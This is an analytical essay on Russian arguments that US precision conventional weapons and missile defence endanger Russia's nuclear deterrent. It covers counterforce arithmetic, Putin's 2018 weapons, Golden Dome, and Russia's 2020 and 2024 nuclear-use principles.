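# Russian arguments that US precision conventional power justifies reliance on nuclear weapons

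## The attack Russia says it fears: precision strike backed by missile defence

Since the early 2010s Vladimir Putin, Russian officers and Russian academics have argued that the United States is acquiring the means to disarm Russia without firing a nuclear weapon. They worry about precision strike and missile defence. Precision strike uses guided non-nuclear weapons accurate enough to destroy a chosen target at long range. Missile defence uses sensors and interceptors meant to destroy missiles or warheads in flight. The Russian argument is that Russia cannot match the conventional forces of the United States and its NATO allies, so it has to rely on nuclear weapons. These people do not all make the same claims, and a president's speech commits the Russian state far more than an officer's article or a professor's opinion does.

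### What a deterrent has to survive

A nuclear deterrent works only if it can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, which strategists call second-strike capability. Counterforce attacks try to remove that capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. States guard against this by spreading their weapons across different kinds of launchers, each hard to destroy for a different reason.

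Russia keeps long-range missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines, and it also has bombers. Concrete and steel protect a missile in a silo, but satellite photographs show where the silo is. A mobile launcher can leave its garrison and hide, and a submarine is safest at sea. Bombers can scatter if they get warning, but they are vulnerable when parked, as Ukraine showed in June 2025 when its drones destroyed seven.

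Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that in March 2026 Russia had about 324 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 13 missile submarines with 16 missiles each and roughly 60 bombers. They count about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads: 892 on ICBMs, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. *Current status* (2026), a page on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists 310 ICBMs as of January, of which 198 are mobile, carried on trucks, and 112 are in silos. It omits the SS-18, an old heavy silo missile of which Kristensen and colleagues still count about 40. Outside estimates are becoming less certain because Russia has released no figures since September 2022 and New START, the last treaty limiting these forces, expired in February 2026.

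Russia says the United States endangers "strategic stability", a term with a narrow and a wide meaning. The narrow one comes from a joint Soviet-American statement of June 1990. The Russian arms-control scholar Alexey Arbatov (2019) recounts in *Nuclear Deterrence* that the two governments defined stability as a relationship in which neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. They agreed to favour weapons that survive attack and to keep defences from cancelling out retaliation. Zolotarev (2017), then deputy director of Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies, thought in *Strategic Stability Revisited* that precision weapons of every range invited a wider reading. At its widest, the term covers almost any US military advantage. A Russian complaint can therefore be accurate about American superiority without showing instability as defined in 1990, because superiority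 gives neither side a reason to strike first so long as the other can retaliate.

### The scenario and its history

Russian planners expect a war with NATO to open with a massed aerospace attack, a large US missile and air strike on command centres, air defences and nuclear forces. RAND's *Russian Military Strategy* reconstructs the expected sequence from Russian sources. Cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships would first hit political and military command posts and early-warning radars. Drones, missiles and tactical aircraft would then attack military command posts and air defences.

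The disarming version of the argument adds two steps. With Russia partly blinded, precision weapons destroy its silos, mobile launchers, submarines in port and parked bombers. Russia then launches its few surviving missiles in an uncoordinated salvo, small enough for missile defence to intercept. Because the attacker uses no nuclear weapons, the decision to break the nuclear taboo would fall to the Russian president rather than the American one, and he would have to make it with a depleted arsenal against an enemy whose nuclear forces were untouched.

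Moscow's fear of such an opening strike predates the weapons it now cites. Zolotarev recalls that in the 1980s, nuclear-armed US Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe made a "decapitation strike" on the Soviet leadership possible. Moscow accepted the 1987 treaty banning such missiles even though it had to scrap far more than Washington.

The conventional version took shape in the next decade. In 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before its ground forces attacked, using cruise missiles and guided bombs against command centres and air defences. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and achieved its aims in Kosovo without a ground invasion. Zolotarev names Yugoslavia as the first thing that made Russia distrust US policy. Neither Iraq nor Yugoslavia had nuclear weapons, and a Russian officer could easily conclude that having them would deter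 such an attack. But the two countries had no hardened missile silos, so the wars provided little evidence about whether conventional strikes could destroy a nuclear arsenal.

In February 2012, Putin was prime minister and running for president again. In a campaign article, published in English as HuffPost UK's *Being Strong*, he predicted that long-range precision weapons would spread and said that US and NATO missile defence was pushing Russia to strengthen its aerospace defences. He also called a war between nuclear powers unlikely. In July 2013, according to Interfax's *Putin* (2013), he told war veterans that Russia would develop precision weapons as capable in combat as weapons of mass destruction. Building Russian precision weapons was therefore part of his response to American ones at that stage.

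In his address to parliament on 12 December 2013, Vladimir Putin said that the growth of foreign precision weapons, combined with missile defence, could "bring to naught" earlier agreements on nuclear arms and upset the strategic balance (Interfax, 2013). Washington had announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. Putin also warned of a "disarming instantaneous global strike". The Moscow Times (2013) took this as a veiled reference to Prompt Global Strike, the US programme to hit any target on Earth with a conventional weapon within about an hour.

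The programme had already shrunk by then. Baklitskiy (2020) writes in *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability*, a paper for the Moscow-based PIR Center, that the Bush administration considered putting conventional warheads on ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles but shelved the idea in 2008 as too provocative. Work moved to boost-glide vehicles, which manoeuvre towards the target after a rocket accelerates them to more than five times the speed of sound. The focus became regional under Barack Obama. When Baklitskiy wrote, the US armed services had several research projects but no approved programme to produce such a glider.

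In September 2025, CNA, a US defence research organisation, reported on Russian military thought since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It found that the war had amplified Russian military writers' old fears but produced no new ones. Their main concerns are still Prompt Global Strike and missile defence, now including the planned Golden Dome system, and the scenario they fear is still a massed aerospace attack. They now think Russia is even further behind NATO in conventional strength, because the war has worn down its army. CNA also found that the Russian military does not seem to regard Western strike weapons as infallible, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a strike could completely disarm Russia.

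Russian thinking has since become more aggressive, at least on paper. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Floats Pre-Emptive ‘Intimidation’ Strike to Counter U.S. Strategy* (2026), academics of the Russian Aerospace Force described American plans for combined operations in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace as an existential threat, and proposed a pre-emptive strike with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. These academics do not set policy, but their proposal follows naturally from the scenario, because if the opening strike decides the war, waiting for it is a mistake.

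### A worked example

How many launchers would be left after such an attack? A simple formula gives a first answer:

Survivors = U + L × (1 − p)^k

U is the number of launchers the attacker has not located, and L is the number it has located. Each weapon destroys its target with probability p, and the attacker aims k weapons at each target. The last term is the chance that a located launcher survives all k shots.

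These figures are illustrative. Suppose Russia has 300 launchers, close to its actual land-based force, and the attacker aims two weapons at each, each with an 80% chance of destroying it. A located launcher then has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving. If the attacker has located all 300, about 12 survive. If it has lost track of 100 in the forests, those 100 survive along with about 8 of the other 200, making 108. If each surviving launcher fires four warheads and the defence stops 44 in total, 4 warheads get through in the first case and 388 in the second.

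| Illustrative case | Surviving launchers | Warheads fired | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 located | 12 | 48 | 4 |
| 100 not located | 108 | 432 | 388 |
| All located, but p is only 0.5 | 75 | 300 | 256 |
| All located, one submarine at sea with 16 missiles | 12, plus the submarine | 112 | 68 |

Buying more missiles does little to help the attacker destroy launchers it cannot find. A third weapon on every located target cuts the 12 survivors to two or three, but reduces the 108 only to about 102. In the first case, one submarine at sea matters more than anything the attacker does on land, because it alone carries more warheads than the defence can stop.

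Some of the inputs are generous to one side or the other. The figure of 44 interceptions comes from the force of 44 long-range interceptors that the United States completed in Alaska and California in 2017. To reach it, every interceptor would have to hit a real warhead rather than a decoy, whereas a defender would normally fire several at each target. Ship-based interceptors could add to the total. Four warheads per missile is too many for Russia's present ICBMs, which average three. With three, the defence stops every warhead in the first case, and 280 arrive in the second.

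Whether 4 or 388 warheads would deter depends on what counts as unacceptable damage. Zolotarev cites the criterion of Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, which was 400 to 500 warheads of one megaton each, enough to kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 70% of its industry. The 388 fall short of that, especially since most Russian warheads are smaller than a megaton. But American studies of the 1950s, which Zolotarev also cites, suggested that 50 weapons could kill 40% of a population. He doubts that political leaders reason in such totals. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had ten times the Soviet nuclear potential and was still deterred. A president who does not reason in such totals would not accept even four warheads on American cities.

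### Whether the United States could do it

In 2020 Baklitskiy concluded that the US arsenal of precision weapons did not allow a successful counterforce strike on Russia's strategic forces. He reported that most Russian experts agreed, for reasons that mostly fit the formula. Conventional warheads are weak, which lowers p, and reconnaissance is difficult, which raises the number of launchers the attacker cannot find. The US had too few of the weapons. Surprise is also impossible, so not all the launchers would remain in place, which the formula does not account for. Baklitskiy mentions the Russian military writer Konstantin Sivkov among those who think a conventional disarming strike could succeed, and notes that the American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have raised the possibility too. He also allows that the same weapons could assist a nuclear first strike.

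Arbatov's scepticism is more qualified. He considers it highly uncertain whether conventional weapons will be accurate enough to destroy silos and underground command posts, or able to destroy mobile missiles. But he has no doubt that existing cruise missiles can destroy softer targets: early-warning radars, the light shelters of mobile ICBMs, submarines in port, bombers at their bases and the stations that control satellites.

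Plesch and Galileo (2024) make the strongest case on the other side in *Masters of the Air*, arguing that the United States and its allies have a plausible present-day capacity to pre-empt Russian and Chinese nuclear forces without nuclear weapons. They count 3,500 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles and 4,400 Tomahawks, against about 150 Russian launchers deep in the interior and 70 Chinese ones. Nearer targets are easier, such as the silos at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow, which are 812 km from Riga, a 53-minute flight for either missile. Plesch and Galileo have a point about numbers, since two weapons for each of 300 launchers comes to only 600. Baklitskiy's complaint about insufficient numbers looks like the weakest of the Russian experts' reasons, at least if the missiles and the aircraft and ships to fire them could be massed in one theatre unnoticed.

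Distance is harder to dismiss. Plesch and Galileo put the farthest Russian missile bases, at Barnaul and Irkutsk, 2,200 and 2,400 km from the edge of Russian airspace, but Arbatov says existing conventional cruise missiles have a range of under 2,000 km. Aircraft would have to carry the missiles into Russian airspace before launching them. At the speed Plesch and Galileo assume, about 914 km an hour, the 2,400 km flight would also take more than two and a half hours, not the two they mention.

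Their treatment of the missiles that survive the strike and are launched is thinner. They imagine 40 fighters firing ten air-to-air missiles at each of 200 launched missiles. That would take 2,000 air-to-air missiles, or 50 per fighter, several times what a fighter carries. They concede that this sketch is oversimplified and call their overall evidence "compelling – if not conclusive". The evidence is good reason to take the question seriously, but it gives little reason to think that any American commander could promise success.

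There is little public evidence that conventional weapons can destroy hardened silos. Plesch and Galileo cite a 2008 demonstration by the manufacturer, Raytheon, in which a 450 kg warhead bored through 5.7 m of a 6 m block of steel-reinforced concrete. They add that shock waves in the ground might do further damage, as British "earthquake" bombs did in the Second World War. They also argue that an attacker need only block the openings of China's tunnels, and the same reasoning could apply to jamming a silo door. But the 2008 target was a concrete block, not a working silo, and a conventional warhead has to land within metres of the right spot, on a defended site, after a long flight. No published test supports the assumption that each weapon has an 80% chance of success.

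The attack would also take an hour or two, which is ample time for Russia to respond if it notices. Putin said in October 2018 that Russia relies on launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The warning system he described monitors launches of strategic missiles, while cruise missiles fly low and are hard for radar to detect, and Plesch and Galileo expect the attacker to swamp Russian radars with drones. But Moscow would know from the loss of its radars that something had begun. An attacker would need hundreds of missiles to reach bases across a continent at nearly the same moment, and would have to trust that no Russian commander concluded from the first explosions that the country was under attack.

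A cautious Russian planner can accept all this and still worry, because silos and submarines have to last for decades and the American arsenal will change in that time. The treaty on ground-launched missiles ended in 2019, and Baklitskiy thought that new US missiles near Russia's borders would add to the danger. Arbatov expects the next generation of conventional weapons to cover intercontinental distances in an hour or less. Even if the US never becomes capable of such an attack, Baklitskiy saw a danger that an American president might believe it was, citing Donald Trump's 2017 claim that US missile defence was 97% effective.

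Command centres are the more immediate weakness. The survivor formula counts launchers, but a launcher is useless without an order to fire, and far fewer people and posts can give that order than there are launchers. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three men are thought to hold the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. An order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. As a partial safeguard against losing them, Russia has one regiment, at Yurya, whose missiles carry no nuclear warheads and are apparently meant to transmit launch codes if the normal channels fail.

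That insurance does not remove the pressure to act before the forces and their commanders are lost. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that the counterforce threat gives Russia a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons on a larger scale than in a carefully limited strike, especially when the threat comes from weapons based in the region.

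## Putin's speech of March 2018 and the weapons it announced

On 1 March 2018, Vladimir Putin announced six new weapons in his annual address to parliament and presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defence. The speech is his fullest public statement of that argument. In *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, the journalists Coalson and Schreck (2018) annotated the Kremlin's transcript for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster, and disputed several of Putin's claims.

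### Putin's reasoning

Putin began with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which he called the cornerstone of international security. The treaty came to limit each side to defending one region. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Putin said that such small defences left an aggressor vulnerable to retaliation, so neither side could use nuclear weapons recklessly. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 (Putin misdated this to 2000) and left the treaty in June 2002. At the time, Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

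In his March 2018 speech, Putin said that after the Soviet collapse the Americans concluded that Russia could not rebuild its forces and that they could ignore its opinion. He said Russia had protested and proposed joint work on missile defence, but Washington had rejected every proposal, "absolutely all of them". Coalson and Schreck qualify this account in their notes. Putin did offer in 2007 to set up a joint system in Azerbaijan, but it soon became clear that Moscow did not expect the offer to lead to anything. In 2016 the US ambassador, John Tefft, said the Russians had walked out of talks on confidence-building measures for NATO's defences in Europe.

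Putin's central argument was that New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, would lose its value if one side could build defences without limit. He listed US interceptors in Alaska and California, a missile defence site in Romania, another nearly finished in Poland, plans for Japan and South Korea, and 35 warships. If Russia did nothing, he said, its nuclear potential would eventually suffer "complete devaluation", because the United States could intercept all its missiles. The new weapons were meant to prevent that and to bring Washington back to negotiations. He said that nobody had wanted to listen to Russia and that they should "listen now".

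US precision weapons hardly figured in the speech. Putin boasted that Russia had increased its number of guided cruise missiles more than thirtyfold. He named only one American precision weapon, the Tomahawk cruise missile, as a comparison for one of the new Russian missiles. He did not mention Prompt Global Strike or a disarming attack, although he had warned of such an attack in 2013. He discussed conventional attack only near the end, when he turned to doctrine. He complained that the Trump administration's new Nuclear Posture Review allowed a nuclear response to conventional and even cyber attacks. He then restated Russia's rule, which allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state.

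Putin said that US missile defence might one day stop Russia's whole arsenal, which is a stronger claim than the disarming scenario requires, because in that scenario the defence only has to stop the weapons that survive a first strike.

### How the six weapons are meant to work

A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of flight, the boost phase. Its warheads then coast through space on a path a defender can calculate, and American long-range interceptors are designed to hit them there.

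Sarmat is a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile of more than 200 tonnes, designed to be harder to intercept. Putin said that it had a short boost phase and carried more warheads than the Soviet missile it replaces, the SS-18 Voevoda. He also said that it could approach over the South Pole, while American defences mainly face north. But Kristensen and colleagues expect it to carry a load close to the Voevoda's, with up to ten warheads plus decoys.

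The other intercontinental weapons do not follow a ballistic path. Avangard is a glider that separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than 20 times the speed of sound, too low for interceptors that work in space. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can, in principle, fly low and far enough to go around defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that crosses the ocean underwater, where missile defences cannot intercept it. Putin named aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure as Poseidon's targets.

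Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Its advertised range of 2,000 km includes the distance the aircraft flies, so it threatens Europe's defences but not the American mainland. Putin revealed almost nothing about Peresvet, a laser. Russia has since deployed it with at least five divisions of truck-mounted missiles to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that one of its purposes may be to blind spy satellites.

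| Weapon | Can strike the United States | Helps against missile defence | Helps Russia's forces survive a precision attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Yes | Yes | No, it sits in a known silo |
| Avangard | Yes | Yes | No, it sits in a known silo |
| Burevestnik | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, its apparent base is a fixed site |
| Poseidon | Yes, on the coast | Yes | Yes, while its submarine is at sea |
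| Kinzhal | No | Against regional defences only | Little, though its aircraft can scatter |
| Peresvet | No | No | Possibly, by hiding mobile launchers |

Four of the six weapons address the problem Putin described in the speech. Few of them would help with the problem he described in 2013, because a missile that can evade every interceptor is useless if a cruise missile destroys it in its silo.

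### Their record up to December 2026

Sarmat was due to enter service in 2018 but did not fly successfully until April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed. In September 2024 a missile blew up at the Plesetsk test site in northern Russia, leaving a large crater where the silo had been. Russian authorities were claiming at the time that Sarmat was already on combat duty, according to *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024). *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports another failure in November 2025, at the Yasny base in the southern Urals.

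Sarmat's second successful flight test took place on 12 May 2026. Kristensen and colleagues place the launch at Plesetsk, while the analysts Liang cites thought Yasny more likely, based on Russian safety notices. Putin claimed afterwards that the missile could fly more than 35,000 km. The reported flight, to the Kura range in Kamchatka, covered about 5,700 km.

He also promised that the first regiment would be on duty by the end of 2026. He had made the same promise for earlier years, but this time it may be kept. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reported that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies had studied a June satellite image of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. They saw an upright, empty vehicle for loading missile sections and a crane of the kind Russia has used to install warheads, but no missile is visible.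 *Россия могла тайно испытать ядерную ракету «Сармат»* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, raises the possibility of a secret third test in the autumn but says the satellite images contain no direct proof. According to The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, investigators who analysed leaked documents blamed the delays on bureaucratic chaos and monopolised production, and found no evidence that sanctions were responsible.

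Russia has had more success with Avangard, putting the first gliders on duty in December 2019 on refurbished Soviet SS-19 missiles. Liang counts 12 now active. The second of the two regiments reportedly finished rearming in December 2023, although Kristensen and colleagues still saw construction there in March 2026.

Burevestnik has the worst record. Kristensen and colleagues count nearly a dozen failed tests. In one, the missile sank at sea, and an attempt to recover it in 2019 killed five scientists and two soldiers. Putin claimed a success in October 2023 without giving details. In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff, reported a flight of 14,000 km in about 15 hours. That is an average of about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner, so a defender who spotted the missile would have hours to send fighters after it. By March 2026, four of nine suspected launcher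 garages were finished at its probable base, beside a warhead store north of Moscow. In August two aircraft that track missile tests arrived on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) described their arrival as a possible sign of another launch. Russia had apparently announced no new flight by early December.

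Poseidon began underwater trials in December 2018. Russia seems to have aborted a test in November 2022. In October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had released a Poseidon and that its reactor had run for a time, but he did not say how far it had travelled. One submarine able to carry it, the *Belgorod*, joined the navy in 2022, and a second, the *Khabarovsk*, was launched in November 2025. Kristensen and colleagues did not consider the weapon operational in March 2026, and Russia plans to deliver it to the navy in 2027.

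Only Kinzhal has been used in combat. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads since March 2022, and many of the missiles have got through. Putin had said it would overcome all existing air and missile defences, but in May 2023 Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot, a system that entered service in the 1980s. Nobody outside Russia can say whether Peresvet has ever blinded a satellite.

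### Forty-four interceptors

Western critics of the speech objected that Russia's existing missiles could do what Putin wanted from the new ones. In February 2018 Russia declared 1,444 deployed strategic warheads. Even if each of the 44 American long-range interceptors had destroyed one, 1,400 would have got through. Five old Voevoda missiles with ten warheads each could have exhausted all 44 interceptors, even without decoys. The missile defence sites in Romania and Poland added little, because they were built against shorter-range missiles from the Middle East, and Russian missiles bound for America would fly north over the Arctic.

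This is also why independent specialists expect little from Sarmat. Pavel Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Space War in May 2026, thought it was realistic to deploy the missile that year but saw no "significant change in the deterrent potential" of Russia's forces. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes Sarmat as a way to keep a fleet of heavy missiles that can hit hardened targets, such as American silos, and cause great destruction even after a surprise attack has destroyed part of Russia's arsenal. That is a sensible reason to replace an ageing missile, and it would hold without a crisis over missile defence.

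Putin gave the speech 17 days before the presidential election. Presidents usually give the address in December, but Coalson and Schreck note that the Kremlin had moved this one to March. Putin set out goals for "the next six years", the length of the term he was about to win. Two days before the speech, the liberal party Yabloko had complained that he was using it as a campaign event. The Kremlin and election officials saw nothing improper.

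The election explains the speech's date and showmanship, including the animated videos, better than it explains the weapons. Putin had spoken of testing a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon in 2004, and Soviet engineers were working on such gliders in the 1980s. This history supports his claim that Russia had given warning. It also means that work on at least one of the weapons he presented as answers to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 began before the withdrawal.

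### Golden Dome and the Russian reply

Russians can reply that 44 interceptors was the wrong number to consider, because a new missile has to get past the defences that will exist several decades from now. Kristensen and colleagues accept that Russian leaders have long seen US missile defence as a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. That view gained some support in November 2020, when a US Navy ship-based interceptor, of a type the Navy could buy in large numbers, destroyed a target resembling an intercontinental missile.

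Putin's specific forecasts have proved less accurate. He spoke of "constant, uncontrolled growth" in American interceptors, but the number in Alaska and California was still 44 in 2025. Japan cancelled its two planned land-based missile defence sites in 2020. Putin called the Polish site "almost complete" in March 2018, but NATO did not declare it ready until July 2024.

Golden Dome supports the Russian argument better. Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025 as a shield for the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with some interceptors in orbit. Earlier administrations had told Moscow that their defences were meant for North Korea and Iran. That reassurance no longer holds, because Trump's order also covers attacks by peer adversaries, which can only mean Russia and China. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish before his term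 ends in January 2029.

Moscow's official response to Golden Dome was uneven at first. On 8 May 2025 a joint Russian-Chinese statement on strategic stability called the project deeply destabilising and accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons on which the ABM Treaty rested. Later that month the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States, but within days the Foreign Ministry said it undermined strategic stability. Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the joint objections in Beijing in May 2026. According to Liang, their shared concerns included missile defence, space interceptors and long-range conventional strike, which Putin had left out in 2018.

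In late 2026 Golden Dome was still under development, and its orbital part would need a very large number of interceptors. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so only a tiny share of the interceptors would be near a given silo during the few minutes when a missile's engines are burning. American technical studies have estimated that one shot at one missile requires from several hundred to more than a thousand interceptors in orbit. At a thousand per missile, one shot at each of Russia's 40 or so remaining Voevodas, launched together from neighbouring silos, would require about 40,000. A shorter boost phase raises the number further, which is the most plausible military argument for replacing the Voevoda with Sarmat.

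Russia also has a cheaper option than exotic weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by putting more warheads on its existing launchers, although this would take months for submarines and years for ICBMs. Igor Korotchenko, who edits the Russian magazine *National Defence* and is not an official, prefers Burevestnik. In an interview with the state broadcaster Vesti, he argued that it flies too low for a system built mainly around orbital interceptors (reported in Mulko 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*). But Trump's order also covers cruise missiles, and an aircraft can chase a missile that flies at airliner speed.

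Even with Golden Dome, the United States is very unlikely to be able to intercept Russia's entire arsenal, which was the fear Putin raised in 2018. But the system might be able to intercept the missiles left after a successful US first strike. It therefore makes Russian worries about such a strike more reasonable, and strengthens Putin's 2013 argument more than his 2018 one.

### After New START

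In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided that Washington did the same and did not upset the balance. He said Russia would watch for interceptors in space in particular. The Trump administration turned him down. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the treaty a "bad deal", and it lapsed in February 2026. Russia says it is keeping to the limits anyway. The State Department thinks Russia "likely exceeded" them at the end of 2025, but has seen no large-scale build-up. This restraint fits better with a worry about American defences in the 2030s than with a belief that they are about to make Russia's arsenal worthless.

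Negotiations have produced little to replace the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China’s Shenzhen*, wrote more warmly in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the three leaders had committed to "maintaining strategic stability", a term Moscow and Washington have used in different senses for years.

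Russia may be moving towards a more dangerous kind of deterrent. In RUSI's *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*, published in October 2026, Sidharth Kaushal forecasts that Russia will improve its weapons rather than add many more, because it is short of resources. He expects it to concentrate on silo-based missiles such as Sarmat, on options for striking early, and on ways to disable the satellites that American targeting and missile defence depend on. Mobile launchers and submarines would become mainly a reserve for retaliation.

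If he is right, Russia will rely most on the missiles that are easiest for an attacker to find, and a president who feared a precision attack would have to launch them quickly, perhaps on a false alarm. What Russia is building does not yet clearly show this shift. It has eight submarines of the new Borei class in service and four more under construction, while its first Sarmat regiment has six silos and, at the last count, perhaps one missile.

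## Nuclear use against a conventional attack: the 2020 principles and "escalate to de-escalate"

Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. Russian officers developed the case for this in the 1990s, when they thought their army was too weak to stop NATO any other way. Western analysts still disagree about how much of that thinking became policy.

### Where "de-escalation" came from

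In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but its military doctrine of that year warned that even limited use could grow into a massive exchange. *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic, 2025) describes how Russian military theorists criticized this warning because they thought it cast doubt on Moscow's will to carry out even a limited strike. The government removed the warning in 1997. In 2000 a new doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to large-scale conventional aggression in "situations critical for national security".

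The best-known version of the theorists' proposal appeared in 1999 in *Military Thought*, the Defence Ministry's journal. Major General Viktor Levshin and two colonels, A. V. Nedelin and M. E. Sosnovsky, called nuclear weapons "a means for deescalating military operations" if deterrence failed and an enemy attacked. Ryan (2020) summarises their plan in *Is 'Escalate to Deescalate' Part of Russia's Nuclear Toolbox?* Russia would use non-strategic nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for a battlefield or region) in phases to intimidate the attacker, and the threat of its strategic weapons would deter the attacker from escalating further.

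A 2003 Defence Ministry paper on the tasks of the armed forces defined "de-escalation of aggression" as forcing the enemy to stop fighting by threatening or carrying out strikes of varying intensity, with conventional weapons, nuclear weapons or both. Minic finds the term in no other doctrinal document. "Escalate to de-escalate" is an American phrase, and Ryan traces its official use to congressional testimony by two Pentagon leaders in June 2015.

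### Why a weaker side might strike first

If Russia were losing a conventional war against NATO, it could accept defeat or launch its whole arsenal and be destroyed in return. Few opponents would believe that it would launch everything to avoid a limited loss. A small nuclear strike is an option between the two. It would do some damage, but its main purpose would be to show that Russia will risk further escalation, and so make NATO weigh its war aims against the chance of all-out nuclear war. This works only if NATO cares less about the outcome than Russia does, and if both sides can keep control after the first explosion.

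NATO reasoned in much the same way during the Cold War, when it expected to lose a tank war to the Soviet Union. Ryan points out that a 2019 US military manual still lists a similar purpose for nuclear weapons: to escalate a conflict "to sue for peace on more favorable terms".

The Russian theorists whom Minic studied wanted the first strike to be "sensational" more than destructive. They counted on Western societies being more sensitive to losses, an assumption that some of their colleagues thought false and dangerous. Most wanted to strike at the start of an invasion, partly because they feared that American precision weapons would destroy Russia's short-range nuclear weapons before anyone could use them. In military exercises between 2004 and 2010, however, Russian forces crossed the nuclear threshold only in the last phase of a war they were losing.

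### The 2020 principles

On 2 June 2020 Putin signed Russia's first public document devoted entirely to nuclear deterrence. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet arms negotiator, examined it the next day in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Sokov, 2020). In his reading, most of the document's list of military dangers concerns NATO's long-range conventional weapons, its ground forces near Russia and its defences, including missile defence. The list covers what Russia wants to deter. The document sets out the conditions for nuclear use separately, so deploying a listed weapon is not in itself a reason for nuclear use.

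The general provisions contain the clause closest to the old idea of de-escalation. It provides that, if war breaks out, nuclear deterrence should prevent escalation and end the fighting "on conditions acceptable to the Russian Federation and (or) its allies" (CNA translation). Sokov thinks this looks like a clear definition of de-escalation, but he reads it as a warning meant to prevent a war, not as a plan for fighting one. The warning and the plan are hard to separate, because the warning would deter little unless Russia had some plan for carrying it out.

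Russia listed four conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons:

- It receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to its territory or that of its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies.
- An enemy attacks government or military sites that Russia needs for nuclear retaliation.
- An enemy attacks Russia with conventional weapons and threatens the very existence of the state.

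The condition about retaliation sites comes directly from the fear of a disarming attack. Sokov calls that scenario far-fetched and questions whether it belonged in the document. But the condition does not require a disarming attack. A few cruise missiles fired at early-warning radars might meet it, and even Arbatov thinks such missiles could destroy the radars. The Russian text also uses the word *vozdeistvie*, which means any kind of action against the sites and could include a cyberattack. In a conventional war, NATO would have ordinary military reasons to hit Russian radars and command posts, and Moscow might take those strikes for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

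The condition about the state's existence sets a much higher but vague bar. Sokov noted that the general provisions speak of protecting "sovereignty and territorial integrity", a wider aim than survival. He gave the example of an attempt to return Crimea to Ukraine by force, which would threaten what Moscow regards as its territory but not Russia's existence.

### The revision of November 2024

Putin settled that inconsistency on 19 November 2024 by making the wider aim the threshold. The new wording in the table follows the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a US Naval War College translation.

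| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional aggression against Russia | Must threaten the very existence of the state | Must pose a "critical threat" to sovereignty and/or territorial integrity |
| Massed air and drone attack | Not a separate condition | Reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off en masse and are crossing the border |
| Belarus | Covered as an ally against ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction | Also covered against conventional aggression, on the same terms as Russia |
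| Non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one | No such rule | Russia treats their aggression as a joint attack |

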